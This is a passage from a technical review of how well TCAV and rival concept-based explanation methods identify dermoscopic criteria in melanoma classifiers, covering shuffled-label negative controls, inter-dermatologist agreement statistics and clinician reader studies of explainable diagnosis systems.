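For the negative control, Rahman and colleagues trained a network on permuted melanoma labels. For each method, they divided the largest effect in this network by the median of the largest effects in the melanoma classifiers. For TCAV, an effect is the mean score minus the mean score for random CAVs. TCAV's ratio was 0.834, above the limit of 0.25 they had set. The ratio was 0.65 at the middle layers and 0.90 at the last ones.

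A high ratio results from how the score is calculated. A network trained on shuffled labels still has a gradient, and its derivative along a CAV for pigmentation is either positive or negative. If the CAV varies little between runs, the sign is the same in every run, and the score is close to 0 or 1 even though the network has learned nothing about melanoma.

The limit also favored methods that measure changes in the logit. The shuffled-label network's logits had a standard deviation of 0.12, against 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers, so any effect on its logits was bound to be small compared with theirs. The two comparison methods had ratios of 0.023 and 0.025. When Rahman and colleagues divided each classifier's effects by the spread of its logits, the ratios rose to 0.47 and 0.45, which also exceed the limit. TCAV still did worse, but one negative control is not enough to rank the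 methods.

They later trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels but did not run TCAV on them. The standard deviations of these networks' logits ranged from 0.05 to 1.97, and 11 of all 18 networks would have met the original limit on the logit scale. Whether a single negative control passes can therefore depend on the seed.

### Two rivals: changing the image and fitting a line

One comparison method, a generated-image audit, creates images with a diffusion model trained on ISIC 2020 that has one adjustable input per criterion. Raising the vascular input from 0 to 1 while keeping the other inputs, the starting noise and the target colour fixed produces a series of artificial lesions. The effect is the average change in the classifier's logit from the first image to the last. A control passed if its own criterion had the largest positive and significant effect for at least three of four starting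 points.

The other method fits a linear model to the 969 real test images, predicting each classifier's logit from seven concept scores and the image's mean colour. A second concept model supplied the scores. The method takes the criterion with the largest coefficient to be the one the classifier uses, and it needs no access to the network's layers.

| Method | Matched controls passed | Profile agreement, same design and different seed | Profile agreement, different classifiers | Negative-control ratio (limit 0.25) | Ratio adjusted for logit spread |
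|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, own code | 11 of 16 | 0.318 | 0.072 | 0.834 | 0.834 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.209 | 0.252 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Generated-image audit | 16 of 16 | 0.883 | 0.717 | 0.023 | 0.47 |
| Linear model of concept scores | 16 of 16 | 0.976 | 0.647 | 0.025 | 0.45 |

The audit failed its own first rule because it did not find veil in the quartile control. It reported +4.9 logits each for vessels and pigmentation and +1.2 for veil, which is probably closer to what that network had learned than TCAV's answer. The audit had an advantage on the matched controls. Three of the generator's inputs (veil, streaks, and dots and globules) did not raise their own criterion more than the other inputs did, and Rahman and colleagues built matched controls only for the other four, so none of the 16 controls tests a criterion on which the audit was likely to fail.

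The same pseudo-labels defined the controls and trained the generator, so an error in them could make the two agree. Rahman and colleagues therefore built 12 more controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation, using labels from the second concept model. The audit passed all of them. Regression structures had too few matched pairs to test this way, so the audit's result for that criterion depends on a single set of labels. Some circularity remains because both concept models learned from the same Derm7pt images.

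The linear model's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because matching removes most of the correlation between the target criterion and the others. Those correlations are what mislead a method based on association. In ordinary training images, a veil and an atypical network often occur together, and a linear model has to divide the credit between them.

The two methods disagreed on the six ISIC 2020 melanoma classifiers, although both had passed every matched control. In the linear model, vascular structures had the largest coefficient for every classifier, and the coefficient for regression structures was always negative. In the audit, increasing regression structures had the opposite effect, raising the melanoma logit by 2.17 on average. Increasing pigmentation raised it by 2.77, while increasing vascular structures raised it by only 0.29 and pigment network by 0.05.

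Part of the conflict over vessels arises because the generator's vascular input also changes other features of the lesion, and some of those changes lowered the logit. When Rahman and colleagues separated the contributions statistically, the vascular change itself added 0.40 to 1.25 logits. They could not explain the conflict over regression structures. The pigmentation input had the same problem as the vascular input, raising the measured veil by 7.2 standard deviations and the measured pigmentation by 3.2. They attributed only 3% to 18% of the pigmentation effect to the veil, but the measured changes explained at most 29% of the variation in the logit.

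The pigmentation effect is the audit's most reliable result. It was positive in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, with five seeds per design, and in all six trained on HAM10000. Adjusted for logit spread, it averaged 1.01 in the six original classifiers, compared with 0.23 in the 18 networks trained on shuffled labels. The effect of regression structures did not replicate on HAM10000, where only one of six classifiers responded clearly.

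### The same comparison on restaurant reviews

Correlated concepts are easier to study in text, because people can change one aspect of a text more easily than one feature of a mole. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect, such as food quality, changed and everything else stayed the same. This produced 15,089 texts. The change in a model's predicted rating between an original and its edited version gives the true effect of that aspect. The researchers compared this effect with the estimates of several explanation methods, including a version of TCAV that keeps the size of the sensitivity.

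Most of the methods did no better than a simple baseline, which looks up another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. S-Learner fits a regression from all the labelled aspects to the model's output, so unlike TCAV, it accounts for the other aspects when estimating the effect of one. *MCCE* (2024) describes it as one of the top performers in that comparison. This gives some support for fitting all the criteria together in dermoscopy, although a diner's opinion of the food is much easier to label than an irregular streak.

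### How much the failures count against TCAV

Rahman and colleagues limit their conclusion to the implementations and layers they studied, for good reasons. Half of the settings used a late layer, even though the gradient is constant at the last layers of the two convolutional designs. Averaging activations over positions also discards information that Kim and colleagues keep by flattening them, and this averaging may have caused the transformer failures. The three methods also had to meet different standards. TCAV had to succeed in 6 of 8 settings and the audit in 3 of 4, whereas the linear model had only one setting and no significance test.

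The concept images also put TCAV at a disadvantage. The controls came from matched pairs, but the concept images were simply those with the highest pseudo-labels, so they also showed correlated criteria. A failure on a matched control could therefore be due to the concept images. The paper describes the random images as coming from the rest of "the same pool", presumably the remaining training images. If they came from the rest of the top tenth instead, they would show the criterion too, and the CAVs would be close to noise.

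The random CAVs were a poor baseline because all 20 null runs compared one fixed random set with other random sets, instead of varying both sets as in *Explaining Explainability*. If the fixed set happens to contain darker lesions, every null run is biased in the same direction. By the earlier formula for correlated runs, 20 such runs are equivalent to about three independent ones if the CAVs are differences of means and the layer's scores are saturated.

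The remaining limits affect all the methods. Models produced the labels for every control, and although each control's training target is known, the features it uses are not. A network trained on vascular pseudo-labels might use redness, and a method that failed to name vessels would then be right. Rahman and colleagues also reduced every image to 128 × 128 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224 for the classifier. The reduction would shrink a pigment line five pixels wide in a photograph 1,000 pixels across to about 0.6 of a pixel, so the controls may have learned the colour and darkness that accompany a criterion instead of its structure.

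The researchers designed the matched controls after the first rule failed. They wrote each later rule into the code before the run that tested it, but did not register the rules with an outside body. The results come from one preprint, and no other group appears to have repeated them. I take the result of 11 of 12 on convolutional networks as moderate evidence that TCAV can find a single criterion a network was trained on. I take the transformer and Captum results as evidence only about the particular settings tested.

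### A fairer test

A fairer test would judge TCAV at layers followed by several non-linear steps and report the last layer separately. For a transformer, it would use the class token or keep all the tokens separate. It would also include pattern-based CAVs, which Rahman and colleagues suggest may behave differently, and the smooth score of Schnoor and colleagues, which would stop near-zero sensitivities from counting as much as large ones.

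The concept images should come from a different source than the control's labels. Controls trained on pseudo-labels could be tested with expert-labelled concept images, matched on diagnosis and the other criteria. Rahman and colleagues had expert-labelled Derm7pt sets but left them out of the pass rule, and they did not run TCAV on the 12 controls with the second set of labels. Running it on those controls would be an easy first step because the networks already exist.

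Running TCAV on the 18 networks trained on shuffled labels would show how often it finds a criterion when there is none to find. This matters because the audit's ranking rule would have accepted 4 of the 18 as pigmentation controls and one as a pigment-network control. A better statistic was the margin by which the target's effect exceeded the largest other effect, divided by the spread of the logits. It separated the real controls for pigment network and vascular structures, and 7 of the 8 for pigmentation, from all 18 shuffled-label networks. For regression structures, the margins were close to zero. An equivalent statistic for TCAV would need the size of the sensitivity as well as its sign.

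With $R$ negative controls, the smallest possible p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{R + 1}$$

With 18 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.053, so it takes 19 to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. Untrained networks would take less computation, but Pfau and colleagues warn that CAVs from such networks are often less accurate, so a low false-alarm rate on them may not carry over to trained classifiers.

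The test would also need controls for the three missing criteria, larger images, and some controls in which the criteria are correlated, as they are in real training data. A concept model could be used as the classifier to provide these controls without further training. Its outputs for the seven criteria can be added with chosen weights, for example 1 for pigment network, 0.5 for veil and 0 for streaks, to make an artificial melanoma logit. TCAV should then give high scores for network and veil and find no separate effect for streaks, even though streaks often accompany both. Matched controls alone don't test whether a method can separate correlated criteria, a problem that arises with every melanoma classifier.

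## Comparing the scores with clinicians' expectations

Nobody knows which criteria an ordinary melanoma classifier uses, so researchers usually compare its TCAV scores with what a dermatologist would expect. Lucieri and colleagues made this comparison after computing the scores, which makes almost any result easy to accept. For example, when the suspicious criteria also raised the logit for harmless keratoses, they cited a study that could explain it. The comparison can only show that an expectation was wrong if researchers wrote it down before computing the scores.

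### Fixing the prediction in advance

Several dermatologists can each fill in a sheet, without conferring, that lists every concept and every diagnosis. For each pair they write "raises", "lowers", "no effect" or "no opinion". The entries on which they agree become the predictions. For a classifier with melanoma and nevus outputs, the sheet would probably look like this:

| Concept | Melanoma logit | Nevus logit |
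|---|---|---|
| Atypical network, blue-whitish veil, atypical vessels | Raises | Lowers |
| Irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, irregular blotches, regression structures | Raises | Lowers |
| Typical network, regular streaks, regular dots and globules | Lowers | Raises |
| Rulers, hair, ink, dark corners | No effect | No effect |

If the classifier also has a keratosis output, most of that column should stay blank, because the checklist only distinguishes melanomas from nevi.

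A non-significant t-test does not confirm "no effect", since a small or noisy test can also give that result. A better rule uses the range of scores over separate concept sets or bootstrap samples. The concept raises the logit if the whole range lies above 0.6, lowers it if the whole range lies below 0.4, and has no effect if the whole range lies between the two. Otherwise the result is undecided. The user can choose other limits, but has to set them beforehand and should centre them on the average score of the random CAVs if that is not 0.5. By this rule, irregular streaks with scores from 0.63 to 0.81 would count as a match, while regression structures from 25 PH2 images would almost always be undecided. At a layer with a constant gradient, every CAV scores 0 or 1, so "no effect" is impossible there.

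The next step is to count the matches and compare the count with chance. If the signs for the seven checklist criteria were independent coin tosses, all seven would match with a probability of $(1/2)^7$, or 0.8%, and at least six would match 6.3% of the time. But the CAVs overlap, so their signs tend to agree. Suppose that every two of the seven CAVs have a cosine of 0.5 and that the gradient points in a random direction. In a layer with many numbers, the seven sensitivities then behave, up to scale, like

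$$S_i = \frac{Z_i - Z_0}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_7$ are independent standard normal variables. $S_i$ is positive when $Z_i$ exceeds $Z_0$, so the number of matches is the number of the other seven variables that exceed $Z_0$. Since $Z_0$ is equally likely to have any of the eight ranks, every count from 0 to 7 has a probability of 1/8. A perfect result would occur by chance 12.5% of the time, and six or more matches 25% of the time.

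The real overlap differs from pair to pair, so it is safer to estimate chance from networks trained on shuffled labels. The user counts the matches in each network and checks how many networks do as well as the real classifier. Adding the nevus logit does not help, because its signs mostly mirror those for melanoma.

In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) asked two dermatologists to grade asymmetry, border irregularity and colour variation in 100 melanomas, then grade the same properties in heat maps from five methods. Total or partial agreement between the two sets of grades ranged from 84.6% to 93.6%. These percentages are hard to interpret without a chance level, because the sample contained no nevi, only melanomas that the classifier had identified correctly. A method whose maps looked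 irregular for every lesion would also have agreed well.

### Why the scores cannot test the checklist's points

The seven-point checklist gives major criteria twice the points of minor ones, but TCAV cannot test that ratio because it counts only whether each sensitivity is positive. If a step towards blue-white veil raised the melanoma logit by 2 in every melanoma, and a step towards irregular streaks raised it by 1, both concepts would score 1.

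The mean sensitivity keeps the size of the effect, but it measures the effect per unit of distance in the layer, because every CAV has length 1. A veil may move the activation much further than streaks do. One way to estimate the change in the logit per criterion is to multiply the mean sensitivity $\bar{S}_C$ by the gap between the concept images and the negative images along the CAV:

$$\Delta_C = \bar{S}_C \; v_C \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_N)$$

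For veil, a sensitivity of 0.4 times a gap of 3 gives an estimate of 1.2. For streaks, a sensitivity of 1.0 times a gap of 0.6 gives 0.6. The ratio of the estimates is 2 to 1, as in the checklist, although the sensitivity to streaks is 2.5 times as large. The estimate assumes that the logit changes at a constant rate across the gap, and it includes any difference in diagnosis between the two sets of images.

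The 2-to-1 ratio is also a rough target. For *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016) collected 5,670 evaluations of 477 lesions from 130 readers, most of them regular users of dermoscopy. Atypical vessels had an odds ratio of 3.0 for melanoma, below the 5 originally required for a major criterion. Marked architectural disorder, a chaotic overall layout, had the largest odds ratio, 6.6, but is not on the checklist. A classifier that gave more weight to overall disorder than to vessels would be consistent with these readers' evaluations, even though it departed from the checklist.

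### How far dermatologists agree on the criteria

The expected signs assume that "irregular streaks" means the same thing to everyone who labels them. Researchers measure this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the agreement between readers for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of reader pairs who agree about an image, averaged over the images, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a fraction $q$ of all readings are "present", then $P_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the chance level.

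Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, had five observers in Madrid read 200 dermoscopic images, 99 of them melanomas, without knowing the diagnoses. Two of the five had less than five years' experience with dermoscopy. Agreement (kappa) on the checklist criteria ranged from 0.35 for blue-whitish veil to 0.47 for regression, which the researchers class as fair to moderate. Across all features, kappa was highest for shiny white streaks (0.55) and lowest for structureless brown areas (0.05).

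Carrera's larger group agreed less. Their intraclass correlation, which is also 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34 for veil, 0.26 for atypical vessels, 0.21 for atypical network and 0.11 for regression. Regression had the lowest agreement of these four, although it had the highest of the checklist criteria in Madrid. Differences in training probably explain part of this, since the larger study was open to anyone from medical students to specialists.

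Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, gave experts an easier task. Specialists submitted eight textbook images for each of 31 features, and five experts then read each image. Kappa was close to zero or negative for many features, even where the readers mostly agreed. For veil, pairwise agreement was 80% but kappa was −0.11.

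Those figures fit a case in which all five readers saw a veil in four images and four of the five saw one in the other four. Then 36 of the 40 readings are "present", so $q = 0.9$. Chance agreement is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, slightly more than the observed 0.80, so kappa is negative. Gwet's agreement coefficient (AC) instead estimates chance agreement as $2q(1-q) = 0.18$, which gives 0.76. Both values match the published ones. Gwet's AC describes agreement on these images better, but it shows only that experts recognise clear examples.

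The next table sets human agreement beside the accuracy of the concept vectors that Yan and colleagues built for the suspicious forms in Derm7pt.

| Criterion | Kappa, Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues | Gwet's AC on textbook examples, Liopyris and colleagues | CAV accuracy, Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | 0.42 | 0.58 | 72.5% |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.35 | 0.76 | 70% |
| Atypical vessels | 0.37 | 0.77 dotted, 0.46 linear irregular | 63.3% |
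| Irregular streaks | 0.45 | 0.22 pseudopods, 0.48 radial streaming | 62.5% |
| Irregular dots and globules | 0.38 (globules only) | 0.28 dots, 0.78 globules | 72.5% |
| Irregular blotches | 0.37 | 0.82 | 65% |
| Regression structures | 0.47 | 0.91 granules, 0.72 scar-like areas | 70% |

Across the seven criteria, human agreement is almost uncorrelated with vector accuracy (Spearman's rank correlation between the kappa and accuracy columns is 0.04). Streaks, for example, have the second-highest kappa but the least accurate vector. With so few criteria, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant, and the kappa values all lie within 0.12 of each other, so the comparison could have missed a moderate correlation.

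Disagreement between readers still limits how accurate a CAV can appear. Suppose each reader independently mislabels a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images, and the criterion is truly present in half of them. Then $\kappa = (1 - 2\varepsilon)^2$, and a perfect vector, scored against one reader's labels, would have an accuracy of

$$1 - \varepsilon = \frac{1 + \sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

This gives ceilings of 80% to 84% for the kappa values from Madrid. Each accuracy in the table is at least 8 points below the ceiling for its criterion, so label noise of this size would not fully explain the errors. The larger study's kappa of 0.11 for regression would give a ceiling of 67%, slightly below the 70% that Yan and colleagues measured. Their small test sets could account for that difference, or the Derm7pt labels could be more consistent than those of the 130 readers.

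Experts disagree about the pigment network mostly over which kind is present. When Liopyris and colleagues merged the four kinds of network into one category, the experts agreed in every case, compared with 70% for atypical network alone. They often marked the same part of a lesion as typical and atypical. Training a CAV on "any network" instead of "atypical network" therefore makes the labels more reliable but leaves no clear expected sign. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* likewise reports that experts agreed most on network structures and vessels as broad groups, and least on dots and globules.

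Dermatologists agree more on the diagnosis of a lesion than on its individual dermoscopic criteria. At the Consensus Net Meeting on Dermoscopy, 40 experienced dermoscopists evaluated 108 lesions over the internet. Their agreement was fair to good for all the diagnostic methods but poor for most individual criteria. A panel of dermatologists might therefore agree that irregular streaks should raise the melanoma logit but disagree about which lesions have them.

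Clinicians' expectations also depend on the kind of melanoma. Hunziker, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas*, studied 40 melanomas no wider than 5 mm. Irregular dots appeared in 95% of them and an atypical network in 67.5%, but none had a blue-white veil. TCAV would still give a score for veil on target images like these, but a dermatologist would have little basis for predicting it.

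### How clinicians respond to explanations in their own terms

Reader studies of explanations based on dermoscopic criteria have mostly used models that predict the criteria directly. The best-known system, from the German Cancer Research Center, is described in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi from HAM10000 with criteria from a fixed list and outlined where they saw them. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 to predict these criteria. The system diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma criteria, then shows their names and locations. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

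The rule guarantees that the diagnosis depends on the predicted criteria, so no concept test is needed to show it. A test could still check whether the output named "grey patterns" responds to grey patterns or to something that occurs alongside them.

In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation. The diagnosis without the explanation raised their mean balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. The table compares the last two steps and adds the result of *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up in which 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images.

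| Measure | Diagnosis only | With explanation | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, 2024 study | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| Agreement with the system, 2024 study | 77.1% | 79.5% | 0.009 |
| Agreement when the system was wrong, 2024 study | 63.0% | 67.9% | 0.126 |
| Balanced accuracy, 2025 study | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |

In the 2024 study, the explanations also raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, both highly significant, but their accuracy hardly changed. The gain of 2.8 points in the 2025 study equals less than half an image per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. In both studies, the clinicians saw each image first without the explanation and then with it, so part of the gains may come from seeing the lesion a second time.

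Clinicians' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the system's diagnosis than on how much its criteria overlapped with their own. The mean trust score was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they did not. Among cases of agreement, trust was only weakly correlated with the overlap in criteria (0.087). The correlation was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and slightly negative when both diagnosed nevus.

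Chanda and colleagues used the Dice coefficient to measure how far their system and clinicians chose the same criteria. The coefficient is twice the number of shared criteria divided by the total number both chose. It averaged 0.27 between system and clinician and 0.28 between two clinicians. They call the system's agreement with clinicians strong alignment. The system agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, but an overlap of 0.27 means that most of the chosen criteria did not match. A concept test that compares a network with one dermatologist's list would have the same limit, because clinicians often choose different criteria.

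They consider analyses of concept vectors over a whole dataset well suited to quality assurance of a network but unsuitable for explaining a single lesion. That is fair for TCAV, whose score describes a set of images, but it leaves out ExAID, which turns concept vectors into sentences about individual lesions. They note that ExAID's developers had not evaluated its influence on dermatologists, but they did not show TCAV scores to clinicians in their own studies either, so the gains in trust and confidence cannot be credited to TCAV. The results still suggest a risk. If familiar criteria raise trust more than they raise accuracy, a list of plausible scores could do the same for a classifier that relies on something else.

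Ratings are even weaker evidence. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes reports about asymmetry, border and colour. Three dermatologists rated its interpretability 4.60 out of 5 on average. A high rating shows that the reports were easy to follow, but a report can be easy to follow and still misdescribe the network.

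### What a match is worth

A match between a score and its prediction is evidence that the classifier uses a criterion only if the match would be less likely otherwise. Bayes' rule states this in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{uses} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{does not} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{uses})}{P(\text{does not})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{uses})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{does not})}$$

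Suppose that the score for irregular streaks would have the expected sign 95% of the time if the classifier used them. If the concept set contains many more melanomas than the negative set, a vector that tracks only the diagnosis would also give the expected sign about 95% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is then 1, so the expected sign is not evidence that the classifier uses streaks. If both sets contain only nevi, the vector cannot separate them by diagnosis. The probabilities might then be 90% and 50%, a ratio of 1.8, and the expected sign would raise the probability that the classifier uses streaks from 50% to 64%.

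These probabilities are invented, but they show why seven matches from ordinary concept sets can be weaker evidence than one match from a carefully matched set. Comparing the count with that of shuffled-label networks does not solve the problem, because those networks have not learned to recognise melanoma. A classifier that has learned to recognise it by any route, including ink, could produce more matches than they do if its concept vectors mostly encode the diagnosis.

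A match between score and expectation is more informative when clinicians expect something that the diagnosis alone would not predict. The artifact rows of the prediction sheet can provide such cases. If melanomas in the collection have more ink, a vector for ink should raise the melanoma logit in a classifier that uses this correlation, but dermatologists predict no effect. A score that stays near 0.5 over several concept sets supports their prediction, provided the CAV separates images with and without ink.

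### What a mismatch can reveal

Suppose that irregular blotches score 0.2 for melanoma, with a range well below 0.4. The vector is the first thing to check, because it may reflect hair, body site or another criterion. If it does represent irregular blotches, the error may be in the labels, the model or the clinicians' expectation.

Labels caused a mismatch with clinicians' expectations in the German system. Its most common reason for diagnosing a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a harmless lesion that looks like a melanoma. In the preprint of the first reader study, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) trace this to one annotator who had chosen that label for most of the nevi. Many participants disagreed with this reason. The annotators also knew each lesion's diagnosis, which prevented wrong diagnoses but probably encouraged them to look for criteria that fitted. For blotches, two dermatologists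 could relabel the concept images without knowing the diagnosis, and the user could then recompute the score using only the images they agreed on.

If the score stays at 0.2, the classifier may have learned to treat irregular blotches as evidence against melanoma, and it should then miss a larger share of melanomas with irregular blotches than of those without. Derm7pt has about 140 melanomas with irregular blotches and 112 without. If the classifier recognises about 75% of melanomas overall, the standard error of the difference in recognition rate is about 5.5 percentage points, so only a gap of about 11 points or more would be clear. The images must not come from the classifier's training set. A gap would also need a check against the other criteria, since melanomas with blotches may differ in thickness or size.

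The third possibility is that the classifier is right about the images it was trained on. Among the 190 atypical lesions in the super-high magnification study, irregular blotches were slightly more common in benign lesions than in malignant ones. Training on similar lesions would not teach a network to count them as evidence of melanoma. Calculating the criterion's odds ratio in the training collection would show whether this applies, but most large collections lack expert labels for the criteria.

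The classifier may also respond to a real visual cue that is not on the checklist. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that by guiding their system towards human-like explanations, they gave up its potential to recognise patterns that people do not notice. A classifier trained only on diagnoses could still recognise such patterns, and a mismatch is one of the few ways TCAV could hint at them. The user could sort the target melanomas by their sensitivity to the blotch vector, show dermatologists the images from the two ends of the list without the scores, and ask whether they can describe a difference. If they can, the user can define the feature as a new concept with its own example images and its own prediction.
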